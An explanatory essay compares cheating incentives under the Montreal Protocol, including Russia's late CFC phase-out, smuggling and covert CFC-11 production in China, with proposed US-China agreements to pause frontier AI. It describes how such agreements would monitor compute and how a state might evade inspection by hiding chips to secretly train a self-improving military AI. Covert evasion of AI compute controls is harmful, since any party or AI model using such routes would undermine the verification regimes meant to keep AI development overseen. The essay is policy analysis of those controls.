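# Cheating incentives in AI agreements and in the ozone treaty

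## What are the ozone treaty and the AI agreements it is compared with?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 international treaty whose members phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. When a member breaks the rules, the others usually respond with advice, money and a timetable for returning to compliance. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) cites the treaty, along with nuclear arms control and the Paris climate accord, as evidence that rival powers can agree on limits. Gan also asks what a similar agreement on artificial intelligence would need. No such AI agreement exists yet.

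A state that cheated on the ozone treaty by letting its factories keep making CFCs gained income from an industrial gas, but some researchers argue that a state that cheated on an AI agreement and secretly pulled far ahead might gain lasting power over every other state.

### What the Montreal Protocol restricts

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Frank Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs were stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1985 scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported abnormally low ozone over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

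The treaty limits each country's production and consumption of the listed chemicals, where consumption means production plus imports minus exports. Richer countries froze both at 1986 levels for the main CFCs in 1989 and had to end them by 1996, apart from essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries with low consumption per head had until 2010. A Multilateral Fund, run by seven industrialised and seven developing countries, helps them pay for the phase-out. The parties later added the HCFCs, which were the first replacements for CFCs, and, in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the HFCs, which do not deplete ozone but warm the climate.

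The parties to the ozone treaty are the European Union and 197 states, including every member of the United Nations. Membership was attractive because cheap substitutes existed for the restricted products and members limited trade with outsiders. Each party reports its figures annually to the Ozone Secretariat, a small UN office in Nairobi, and most non-compliance cases start from those figures.

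### How the ozone parties handle a breach

Article 8 of the protocol required the parties to agree on a procedure for determining whether a party has broken its obligations and how to treat one that has. They adopted a provisional version of this non-compliance procedure in London in 1990 and a full one in Copenhagen in 1992, and amended it in Cairo in 1998.

A party that doubts another's compliance can write to the Secretariat with corroborating information. The Secretariat can also open a case itself when it notices a possible breach while preparing its reports. A state can also report itself if it concludes that it cannot meet its obligations despite its "best, bona fide efforts". Few states would do so if the procedure were built around punishment.

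When one party complains about another, the Secretariat has two weeks to pass the complaint to the other party. That party has three months to reply, or longer if circumstances require it, and the file must reach the Implementation Committee within six months of the complaint. The full membership elects the committee's ten parties for two-year terms, taking geographical balance into account. The committee normally meets twice a year. Its task is to find out the facts and likely causes, and to look for "an amicable solution". It can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation. A state whose case is under review takes no part in drafting or adopting the recommendations about it.

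The committee only recommends. The Meeting of the Parties, the yearly conference of all members, decides, and since 1992 it has had an indicative list of measures to choose from:

- assistance, which includes help with collecting and reporting data, technical advice, technology transfer, training and money;
- cautions;
- suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, with or without a time limit, among them rights concerning production, consumption, trade, technology transfer and access to the fund.

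In practice, non-punitive handling means that the parties first answer a breach with explanation, advice, money and a plan for return to compliance, and keep penalties in reserve. The procedure is slow. A contested complaint can take half a year to reach the committee, and the decision then waits for the next yearly meeting. A year's delay does limited damage because the chemicals involved thin the ozone layer over decades.

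### What an AI agreement would restrict

Developers produce an advanced AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of data for weeks or months. The chips and the computing capacity they supply are called compute. An agreement to slow AI down could cap the size of training runs, control who has compute and how they use it, or limit research that produces stronger models from the same chips. Most proposals combine these measures, because a cap on training runs is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are.

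One proposal with detailed terms is "Plan A", a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in every field, is delayed from 2030 to 2040. The group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to the summary that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published with their podcast interview of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors.

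In the scenario that the pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1 describes in *Executive summary*, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029. Each country declares its compute, and all new training runs stop while the two sides negotiate. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. In 2035, when AI systems reach the level of top human experts, the two countries pause frontier development until 2040.

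The two governments do not trust each other, so the terms have to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how they would work. Only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, and all are in the United States, China or places they strongly influence. The two governments would order them to sell only to licensed customers and would post inspectors to check. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the large amounts of power that big data centres use. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of them. The chips would then move to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where auditors from the other side could watch what the chips do.

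The monitoring equipment is not ready. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it needs one to two years of work. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. These estimates come from the people who wrote the plan and a sympathiser, and nobody has yet run such a system between two hostile states.

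Research would also be open, with companies required to publish how they train their models, though conversations with customers would stay private. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Weights are the learned numbers that make up a finished model, and a covert project that obtained them could start with the most advanced AI instead of having to develop it. On the scenario's default path, AI goes from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in only two months, which is why the authors want the weights kept secret. Each government would regulate its own companies and let the other governments check, with no world regulator.

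Kokotajlo wants the parties to destroy the data centres built under the deal if it fails. Compute keeps accumulating during a pause, so the race would otherwise restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much of it as before. In the scenario, China puts its new data centres in Canada and America puts its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the rival's army, on the theory that the owner would wreck its machines before letting the rival seize them. The plan's name for this is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, another summary of the Kokotajlo interview, mentions kill switches controlled by the rival as a further option.

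The plan has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's committee. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan contains a lot about making compute visible and threatening to destroy it, but no decision procedures. The objection seems largely fair. If one side dislikes what it sees in the other's research, the response in the scenario, which hardlyworking1 quotes, is "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". Kokotajlo defends something close to this. He compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs planned together constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project, and he expects hundreds of officials on each side to be in constant contact. That contact might settle many disputes, but the arrangement includes no steps for establishing that a breach has occurred,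 and few measures between talking and destroying data centres.

### What governments have agreed by December 2026

The United States and China have no agreement in force that resembles Plan A. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. The dialogue's aims, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and open a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

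Presidents Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It is unclear from press coverage whether the dialogue held its own formal session.

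An oral understanding about the use of AI in war puts no limit on training runs, compute or research. Bessent insisted that it had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails", but he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

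The United Nations also held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a UN forum that is making progress while China pursues its own alternative institutional structure. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China has promised the other that it will declare its chips, admit inspectors or stop a training run.

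### Breakout and the four payoffs

The case for treating an AI breach differently from an ozone breach rests on two ideas. The first is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can dominate all rivals and none can catch up or resist. People disagree about whether AI could give anyone such a lead. The second is secret defection, which means breaking an agreement while appearing to keep it. A breakout is a secret defection that gets so far that the rival can no longer counter it.

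Most secret defections would fall short of breakout. Plan A assumes that China might hide the 1.5 percent of its chips that inspectors miss and use them to train a military AI. The danger is that this AI would start improving its own successors, with each generation speeding up the next. According to Astral Codex Ten, a project that small would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage in Plan A's calculation. Hiding the chips would breach the agreement immediately, but would lead to breakout only years later, if at all.

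Suppose two states have agreed to a pause, and each must decide whether to keep it or advance in secret, without seeing what the other does. Four letters stand for the possible outcomes for one state.

| | The rival complies | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **This state complies** | C: both keep the pause | S: this state waits while the rival advances |
| **This state advances** | T: this state alone breaks out | R: both race |

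The situation is a prisoners' dilemma if T is worth more than C, C more than R, and R more than S. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom does better by informing on the other, although both would be better off if neither did. If the rival complies, a state gets T by advancing and only C by complying. If the rival advances, the state gets R by advancing and only S by complying. Each state does better by advancing in both cases, so both advance and end up with R, although each would have preferred C.

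For AI, some parts of this ordering are easier to defend than others. Gan ranks C above R because a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development without changing each country's share of strategic control. China has a further reason in Plan A, where it trails the United States and prefers an enforced tie to a race it is losing. S comes last because a state that stops alone gives its rival the lead, and American analysts in the scenario oppose unilateral restraint for that reason. Ranking T above C is doubtful because it holds only if breakout would bring dominance and the winner could control the AI that achieved it.

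The two treaties differ in the size of the gap between T and C, which is the temptation to cheat. The ordering can be the same in both, since a state that went on selling CFCs while everyone else stopped could also come out ahead of a state that complied. But a CFC producer would gain some extra income from an industrial gas, while a state that expects a decisive strategic advantage could gain a permanent position above all others.

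Agreements also last for years, which gives states a way out of the dilemma. A state that cheats this year can expect its partners to stop cooperating once they find out, and losing C in every later year may outweigh one year of T. This threat works only if the partners can still respond when they find out. Gan calls the time available for this the response window. In his model, two rivals can sustain a pause if, for each of them, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance is no greater than the gain from cooperation. Mutual racing remains a stable outcome, so a workable agreement can still fail because each side expects the other to race.

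The ozone parties have always had time to respond to cheating, and a cheating state has always had a working treaty to return to. Their way of handling breaches assumes that the other parties can bring a state back into compliance. This approach may not carry over to AI, because a successful breakout might leave no working agreement to return to.

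## Why was the ozone treaty cheap to keep?

The United States was the largest user of CFCs when governments signed the ozone treaty. Its government estimated that the country would lose heavily by abandoning its cuts, even if every other country kept theirs. For poorer countries, giving up CFCs cost money and, because each used so little, did almost nothing for the ozone above them, so the parties changed the terms to make joining worthwhile for them too. Costs stayed low because substitutes, products that do the same job as the restricted ones, turned out to be cheap. People still disagree about whether the substitutes made the treaty possible or the treaty brought them to market.

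### What the United States stood to gain

An executive order required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to weigh costs and benefits before it limited CFCs. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) compared several kinds of control with a world without controls. One case closely followed the treaty as signed in 1987, with CFC use halved by 1998 and a freeze on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. If most of the world took part, the United States would pay $21 billion and gain $3,575 billion, in 1985 dollars. If it took the same steps alone, it would still pay $21 billion and gain $1,373 billion.

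Nearly all of the benefit came from avoided skin cancer deaths. EPA expected that without controls, the ozone layer would lose at least half its ozone by the end of the 21st century. That would cause about 3.7 million additional deaths among Americans born before 2075, and the treaty would prevent almost all of them. The analysts valued each avoided death at $3 million, and avoided deaths accounted for $3,440 billion of the $3,575 billion in benefits. The rest came from cheaper medical care, better harvests, larger fish catches and other gains.

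*Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Sunstein, reproduces these totals to explain why the United States pushed for the ozone treaty and later rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement. We can also use the totals to roughly calculate the four payoffs. Each number in the table is the net American gain compared with a world in which nobody limits CFCs.

| Billions of 1985 dollars | Other countries make their cuts | Other countries make no cuts |
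|---|---|---|
| **The United States makes its cuts** | C: 3,554 | S: 1,352 |
| **The United States makes no cuts** | T: about 2,202 | R: 0 |

The United States would have saved 21 billion dollars and lost about 1,373 billion if it had dropped its cuts while others kept theirs. Its temptation to cheat, T minus C, was therefore about minus 1,352 billion dollars. Cutting was also the better choice if no other country cut, so on these numbers the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

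The figure for T, 2,202 billion, depends on an assumption, because EPA never modelled a world in which the United States dropped out and the others carried on. It is the full benefit minus the benefit of American action alone, which is correct only if American cuts are worth as much on top of everyone else's as they are by themselves. They are probably worth less. EPA estimated that freezing CFC use at 1986 levels in most of the world would bring 3,314 billion, so further restraint adds fairly little once use has stopped growing. Still, the loss from leaving would have to be about 65 times smaller than 1,373 billion before leaving became worthwhile.

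The analysts modeled one case that went beyond the treaty, in which the United States cut its CFC use by 80 percent while the others stopped at 50. If industry adapted quickly, the deeper cut brought another 14 billion in benefits for another 3 billion in costs. If industry adapted slowly, the extra costs exceeded the extra benefits by 11 billion.

The long horizon is another reason for caution, because companies pay for new equipment now while the avoided cancers are spread over more than a century. EPA discounted future sums at only 2 percent a year, treating a dollar next year as worth about 98 cents today. A higher rate shrinks distant benefits much faster than early costs. At 6 percent, the value of avoided deaths was still about twelve times the cost. In the harshest test, which combined the 6 percent rate with a value of only 2 million dollars per life, the treaty brought 36 billion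 dollars in benefits for 5 billion in costs, and American action alone brought 19 billion for the same 5 billion. Leaving would still have been a mistake then, but by a margin small enough that the weakness in the subtraction starts to matter.

Sunstein concedes that the science left the estimates open to dispute and that the agency may have wanted the agreement to look good. The environmental lawyer Magraw goes further in his reply, *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, arguing that cost-benefit figures for climate change are too speculative to guide policy, because nobody can predict catastrophic shifts, put a price on many of the losses or settle on a discount rate for such long periods. He is writing about Kyoto, and he thinks the uncertainty about ozone was small by comparison. But his point about discounting also applies to the ozone figures, which depend almost entirely on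 how much a government cares about people not yet born.

The published estimates also came too late to persuade anyone to sign, because the final analysis appeared in August 1988, five months after the Senate approved the treaty. Sunstein gives more weight to an earlier study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which settled a dispute inside the Reagan administration by finding lower costs and higher benefits than officials had expected. European governments, whose citizens also faced more skin cancer, were much less eager. France, Italy and Britain wanted to wait for more evidence, and Britain was worried about its own producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. A government that listens mainly to its chemical industry can be tempted to cheat even when cheating would hurt the country as a whole.

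### What poorer countries needed

A ton of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a country's own cuts protect its people only in proportion to its share of world use. For most developing countries that share was tiny. In 1986 India consumed 2,390 tons of CFCs and halons, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). The United States consumed 364,000 tons, about 150 times as much. If India alone had stopped, the ozone layer would hardly have changed, but Indians would have paid more for refrigerators.

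India also expected its use to grow. India and China had nearly 40 percent of the world's population, and as millions of households bought their first refrigerator, the two countries could have cancelled out the reductions made elsewhere. Their governments objected that the rich countries had caused the problem and should not ask others to pay for it.

The original treaty gave developing countries a ten-year grace period, during which they could increase their use of the controlled chemicals up to a specified level before the cuts began. But the delay split the world into an old market and a new one, and by 1997 African governments were complaining that imports of used refrigerators were tying them to obsolete technology. The grace period was also not enough to make most developing countries join. Apart from Mexico, very few did so before 1990.

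That year, at a meeting in London, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, the extra cost of converting a factory or an industry to substitutes. Rich countries contribute according to the scale that sets their United Nations dues. The parties initially budgeted 160 million dollars for 1991 to 1993 and added 80 million for the accession of India and China. By July 2007 contributions had reached 2.27 billion dollars (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*).

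The fund's projects cost little for the amount of chemical use they ended. The World Bank, one of four agencies that carry out projects for the fund, told the parties in 1997 that its 250 million dollars of projects would end more than 50,000 tons of annual use, a one-time cost of about 5,000 dollars per ton. Projects run by two UN agencies, UNDP and UNIDO, cost between 7,000 and 8,000 dollars per ton. The fund was slow to pay out, especially in its first years. Developing countries had also asked for new technology on "preferential and non-commercial terms" but were promised only "fair and most favourable conditions".

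### Why staying outside stopped paying

The parties also made it expensive to stay out. From January 1990 they banned imports of the main CFCs and halons from countries that had not joined, and from 1993 they banned exports to them. They then extended the import ban to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, air conditioners and fire extinguishers. A ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them would have covered much of the electronics trade, but it proved impractical. The treaty's expert panel advised in 1993 that CFCs used to clean circuit boards leave no detectable trace, and the parties dropped the idea.

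India's accession shows how the money and the trade bans worked together. India had been planning to make and use more CFCs, and it resisted joining at first. It joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and the fund had promised to help pay for the phase-out, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The fund and the grace period raised C, the value of complying, while the trade bans lowered what India could earn by continuing outside the treaty. The grace period required no immediate cuts and allowed consumption to grow. By 1994, India's CFC consumption had reached 7,000 tons, almost three times its 1986 level.

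South Korea is a better test of the trade bans, because money cannot explain its decision so easily. Its own production of the chemicals was growing quickly, it could probably have become self-sufficient, and early estimates of its conversion costs were well above what it could expect from the fund. But it exported electronics worth 13.5 billion dollars in 1989, and its main customers were the United States and Europe. A ban on goods made with CFCs would have threatened that trade, and nobody knew then that the parties would drop the idea. South Korea joined in 1992. The OECD says that nobody can separate the effect of the trade bans from that of the fund, public concern and the signals from industry that CFCs were on their way out.

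Barrett argues that a treaty like this must bring countries in, make them comply and still require them to change a great deal. A treaty can easily do one or two of these and fail at the third. Kyoto, he says, failed at all three. A country that exceeded its Kyoto limit by 100 tons was supposed to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period. But each country also had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could insist on a generous one and escape the penalty. No other country had a good reason to enforce the penalty.

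The ozone parties had a reason to carry out their threat to restrict trade with countries outside the treaty. If factories using CFCs could move to one of those countries and sell their goods back to members, the members would pay for cuts that did little good, and their own firms would lose business. Economists call this leakage. A trade ban stops it, so members gain by imposing one, and outsiders have reason to believe they will. Barrett writes that the parties never had to impose the restrictions. The import ban was already in force in 1990, so he presumably means that countries joined before it did them much harm.

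Economists call a treaty self-enforcing when each member prefers keeping it to leaving it, even with no higher authority to compel them. The pressure to join also grew with membership, because each new member left outsiders with a smaller market to trade in. The drafters strengthened this pressure from the start by delaying the treaty's entry into force until at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

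The trade bans worked against countries that openly stayed out of the treaty. A member that secretly kept producing CFCs could still trade and receive money from the fund, at least until the other members found out and used the non-compliance procedure against it. The parties were also reluctant to impose trade bans on one another. In 1997 they agreed that each member should license its imports and exports of the chemicals, partly to stop smuggling, but they rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that did not.

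### Did the treaty or the substitutes come first?

The treaty was easier to keep because replacing CFCs cost less than people had feared. In 1987 American companies sold about $500 million worth of CFCs a year, but the goods and services that involved them were worth $28 billion, and many industries said they had no acceptable alternative. One view is that chemical companies, above all DuPont, the leading American producer, stopped resisting limits because they already had substitutes in sight. The other view is that they started looking seriously for substitutes only after governments had limited CFCs.

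DuPont's position changed over several years:

- In October 1986, eleven months before governments signed the treaty, it announced that companies could be selling replacements for the main CFCs in large quantities within five years if the incentives were right, according to the OECD.
- By the late 1980s its CFC patents had expired and the chemicals no longer earned it large profits. It had already done research on replacements and stood to make money if it could sell them.
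- In 1989 it forecast that HCFCs would replace 30 percent of CFC use by 2000, and that products and methods without any fluorocarbon would replace 32 percent.
- Four years later it had lowered the HCFC forecast to 11 percent and raised the other to 49 percent.

The 1986 announcement is the best evidence that substitutes came first. Sunstein also dates the change in American industry's position to 1986 and says it was apparently due to progress on safe substitutes. The lapsed patents would explain why DuPont did not mind losing the old product. Barrett adds that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed.

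Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone for the US government at the time, remembers it differently. He told Inside Climate News that industry opposed the treaty until the signing and was "flabbergasted" when governments reached a deal, because it thought it had blocked one. Before the signing, he hosted an event on alternatives in Montreal, where company representatives revealed so little that "it was almost a joke". He said that once the treaty existed, the companies looked again at their alternatives and found they had much more than they expected. Andersen was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier and has spent his career supporting the treaty, but his account fits what happened next. The parties had first agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, and in 1992 they brought the complete phase-out in rich countries forward to the end of 1995.

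The two accounts may partly describe different companies. DuPont sold CFCs, while most of the industries that said they could not manage without them were buyers. A producer with a replacement in its laboratory could welcome a limit that its customers still opposed. A producer without one could also profit from a limit, because scarce CFCs would sell at a higher price. EPA expected quotas to transfer $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion from consumers by 2000 through higher prices. It worried that the extra profit would give producers a reason to hold back substitutes, and considered a fee to take that profit away. DuPont's support for controls is therefore weak evidence that its substitutes were ready.

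In its 1986 announcement, DuPont said what it could sell "given appropriate incentives", and buyers had little incentive to switch while CFCs were cheap and legal. Substitutes were probably technically feasible before the treaty, but the treaty created the demand for them.

Many of the replacements came from outside the chemical companies. American aerosol makers turned to hydrocarbons, which saved consumers an estimated 165 million dollars a year. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that its circuit boards needed less cleaning, and cut its annual cleaning costs by more than 300,000 dollars. Some electronics makers switched to cleaning with water. These methods did not depend on a discovery at DuPont, and some were cheaper than CFCs, but companies had little reason to look for them until they had to give up CFCs.

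## What happened when the ozone rules were broken?

Complying with the ozone treaty cost countries little, but a company could still make money by breaking it. In the mid-1990s, Russia announced that its factories would miss the deadline for ending CFC production, and criminals were already smuggling CFCs into western Europe. After 2012, someone secretly made large amounts of a CFC that every country had promised to stop producing. Scientists reported it about five years later.

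### Russia misses the deadline

Russia warned the other parties in October 1994 that it might miss the rich countries' deadline of 1 January 1996, and repeated the warning in 1995 in a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman 1996) follows the case through the treaty's institutions. Because the Soviet Union had joined in 1988 as an industrialised country, Russia inherited the strict timetable and could not draw on the Multilateral Fund for developing countries. Russia had stayed within its limits until 1995 only because its industry had collapsed. Its factories had not changed, so it had to hold down output, buy expensive foreign substitutes or break the treaty.

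Russia asked for up to five more years, freedom to keep exporting, and money. It argued that the collapse of the Soviet Union was force majeure, an event beyond its control that excused its non-compliance. The Implementation Committee treated Russia's statements as a self-report under the non-compliance procedure, although Russia had not called them that. The Committee negotiated with the Russian delegation, but the two sides could not agree on monitoring or trade.

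In December 1995 the parties offered Russia help but also restricted its trade, as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* records. They allowed Russia to export the controlled chemicals to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, if it ensured that nobody there resold them. The wording left unclear whether Russia could sell to anyone else, and Russia later restricted its exports to developing countries too. The parties also recommended international aid, on condition that Russia settled any questions about its reports with the committee. Russia demanded a vote and complained that the parties had chosen their harshest measure before trying gentler ones. They adopted the decision anyway, reasoning that one objection does not prevent a consensus.

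The aid came from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, which released it in three instalments with conditions attached. The first grant was $8.6 million to replace CFCs in aerosol cans, and the company that received it had to add $5.6 million of its own. Russia's use of CFCs fell from 20,990 ozone-weighted tons in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, when the limit was zero apart from essential uses. In 1998 Russia promised to end production and consumption by 1 June 2000. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, the parties agreed to treat Russia as a member in good standing while it kept to the plan, and warned that they would otherwise consider cutting off the supply of CFCs.

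The grants first went to companies that used CFCs. These users were reluctant to convert while Russian plants sold the chemicals cheaply, and the plants had no reason to stop while users kept buying, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004). Output of ozone-depleting chemicals doubled from 14,196 weighted tons in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000. The World Bank therefore raised money, mostly from individual donor governments, to close seven producers. The producers got their money only after inspectors confirmed that the plants had shut, and the bank planned to monitor the sites for five years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*.

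Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000 but closed CFC production on 20 December 2000, almost exactly five years late. It had wanted a five-year extension, which the parties never formally granted.

Closing the plants cost about $26 million, or roughly $900 for each ton they made in their last year. That is only a rough measure of what the business was worth to its owners, because the Russian government was also banning production and the treaty's parties had threatened trade measures.

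Some developing countries thought Russia was treated too leniently. At a meeting in Geneva in August 1996, a member of the Indian delegation complained of "kid-glove treatment", according to Down To Earth's *A bracketed meeting in Geneva*. The complaint was partly about illegal exports, which the committee had refused to charge Russia with. The parties found Russia in breach of its phase-out obligations later that year, but they continued the aid under the same conditions.

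### CFC smuggling in the 1990s

Russian CFCs were reaching the European Union illegally before the parties limited Russia's exports. The Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, estimated that illegal imports from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled all that the EU allowed its own manufacturers to make that year. Werksman cites the estimate in a footnote, without tonnages. Smuggling is hard to measure, so the figure can only be approximate, but even half that amount would have been serious.

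Smuggling CFCs was profitable because the treaty cut their supply faster than people replaced the refrigerators and air conditioners that needed them. Prices rose in countries that enforced the cuts, while Russian plants kept making CFCs cheaply. Smugglers could take a share of the extra profit that legal producers made from the scarcity.

Taxes made smuggling CFCs more profitable. The US tax on the main CFCs was $5.35 a pound in 1995, or about $11,800 a metric ton. A trader who brought in 20 tons without paying it saved about $236,000, not counting any difference in the price of the chemical itself. That is a lot of money for a small trading company, though negligible for a government.

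The treaty's reporting system was poorly suited to catching smugglers, because governments can only report the trade they know about. Inspectors also had trouble checking labels, because the rules treated new and recycled CFCs differently even though they are the same chemical. In 1996 the parties required Russia to report the supplier, recipient and quantity of the CFCs it traded, and whether they were new, recovered or recycled (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision VIII/25*).

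A stricter response could have made the problem worse. The treaty's technical panel advised against banning Russian sales to neighbouring states, because buyers there might turn to the black market or to idle factories in countries outside the treaty, such as Tajikistan. The Russian plants closed in 2000, which removed a large source of cheap CFCs. Nobody could recover the CFCs that had already leaked, and CFC-11, one of the main ones, stays in the air for about 50 years.

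### Why did CFC-11 emissions rise after 2012?

Manufacturers used CFC-11 to make the bubbles in insulating foam. The treaty required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. But in 2008, old foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tons of the gas, which was slowly leaking out. Scientists expected emissions to fall as this stock shrank, so that the amount in the atmosphere would drop faster.

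Measurements by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) at remote sites around the world showed that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the gas's concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

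Researchers looked for signs that CFC-11 emissions had increased. Most CFC-11 escapes in the northern hemisphere and takes time to spread south, so new emissions should widen the gap in concentration between the hemispheres. After 2012 the gap grew by half. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, the researchers also compared CFC-11 with industrial gases that arrive on the autumn winds from eastern Asia. CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with those of the other gases only after 2012.

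A simple model of the atmosphere gave average emissions of 54,000 tons a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tons, plus or minus 5,000. Some of the slowdown could have come from changes in the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys the gas. The team's more detailed simulations suggested that the simple model might have overstated the increase by as much as half. But none of the simulations with constant emissions reproduced the growing gap between the hemispheres.

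Montzka and his co-authors then considered where the extra gas could have come from:

- Leaks from old foam could explain it only if the stock was losing gas about twice as fast, in proportion, as 15 years earlier.
- Demolition of old buildings should have raised emissions first in the countries that used most CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014.
- Factories can make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but the authors expected the amounts to be small and the factories to capture most of it.

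They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

Emissions began rising around 2013, but the paper did not appear until May 2018, partly because the rise was hard to measure. The new emissions were small compared with the leaks from old foam, and shifts in the winds can distort estimates of global emissions for three to five years. In 2014, scientists would have had little evidence of a breach.

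### Who was making it?

Measurements from Hawaii could point to eastern Asia but not to the country responsible. Scientists narrowed the search with stations closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the wind brings a burst of CFC-11 to one of these stations, scientists can use a model of air movements to calculate where it came from.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase in emissions in 2014–2017 to eastern mainland China. That is roughly 5,000 to 8,000 of the 13,000 extra tons a year. Most came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. The method could not identify the industry responsible, and two years later scientists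 still had not located the rest of the increase.

Researchers from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already posed as buyers and talked to foam producers and traders. Eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces admitted to using CFC-11, and their executives described it as common practice, according to the group's report *Blowing It* (July 2018). The group calculated that this level of use could explain most of the emissions that Montzka's team had found. A campaign group has an interest in a dramatic result, and sellers may exaggerate to a possible customer, but laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies that the group had investigated.

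The foam makers said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. The total gain depends on how much they bought. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated that secret production averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tons a year between 2013 and 2018. Most of it probably went into foam that traps the gas, so production was much larger than the emissions it caused. The upper end is less plausible than the lower end because it is about twice the highest annual production that developing countries ever reported, in the late 1990s.

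If foam makers saved $1,000 on each ton, the industry saved $25 million to $100 million a year, divided among many companies. That could keep a small firm with thin margins in business. It would hardly register in China's public finances, and it would have given the Chinese government nothing to use against another country.

### How emissions came down again

China's environment ministry rejected the scientists' findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise the penalties for making CFC-11. The authorities inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and closed some illegal plants. An association of Chinese plastics companies urged its industry to boycott illegal foaming agents.

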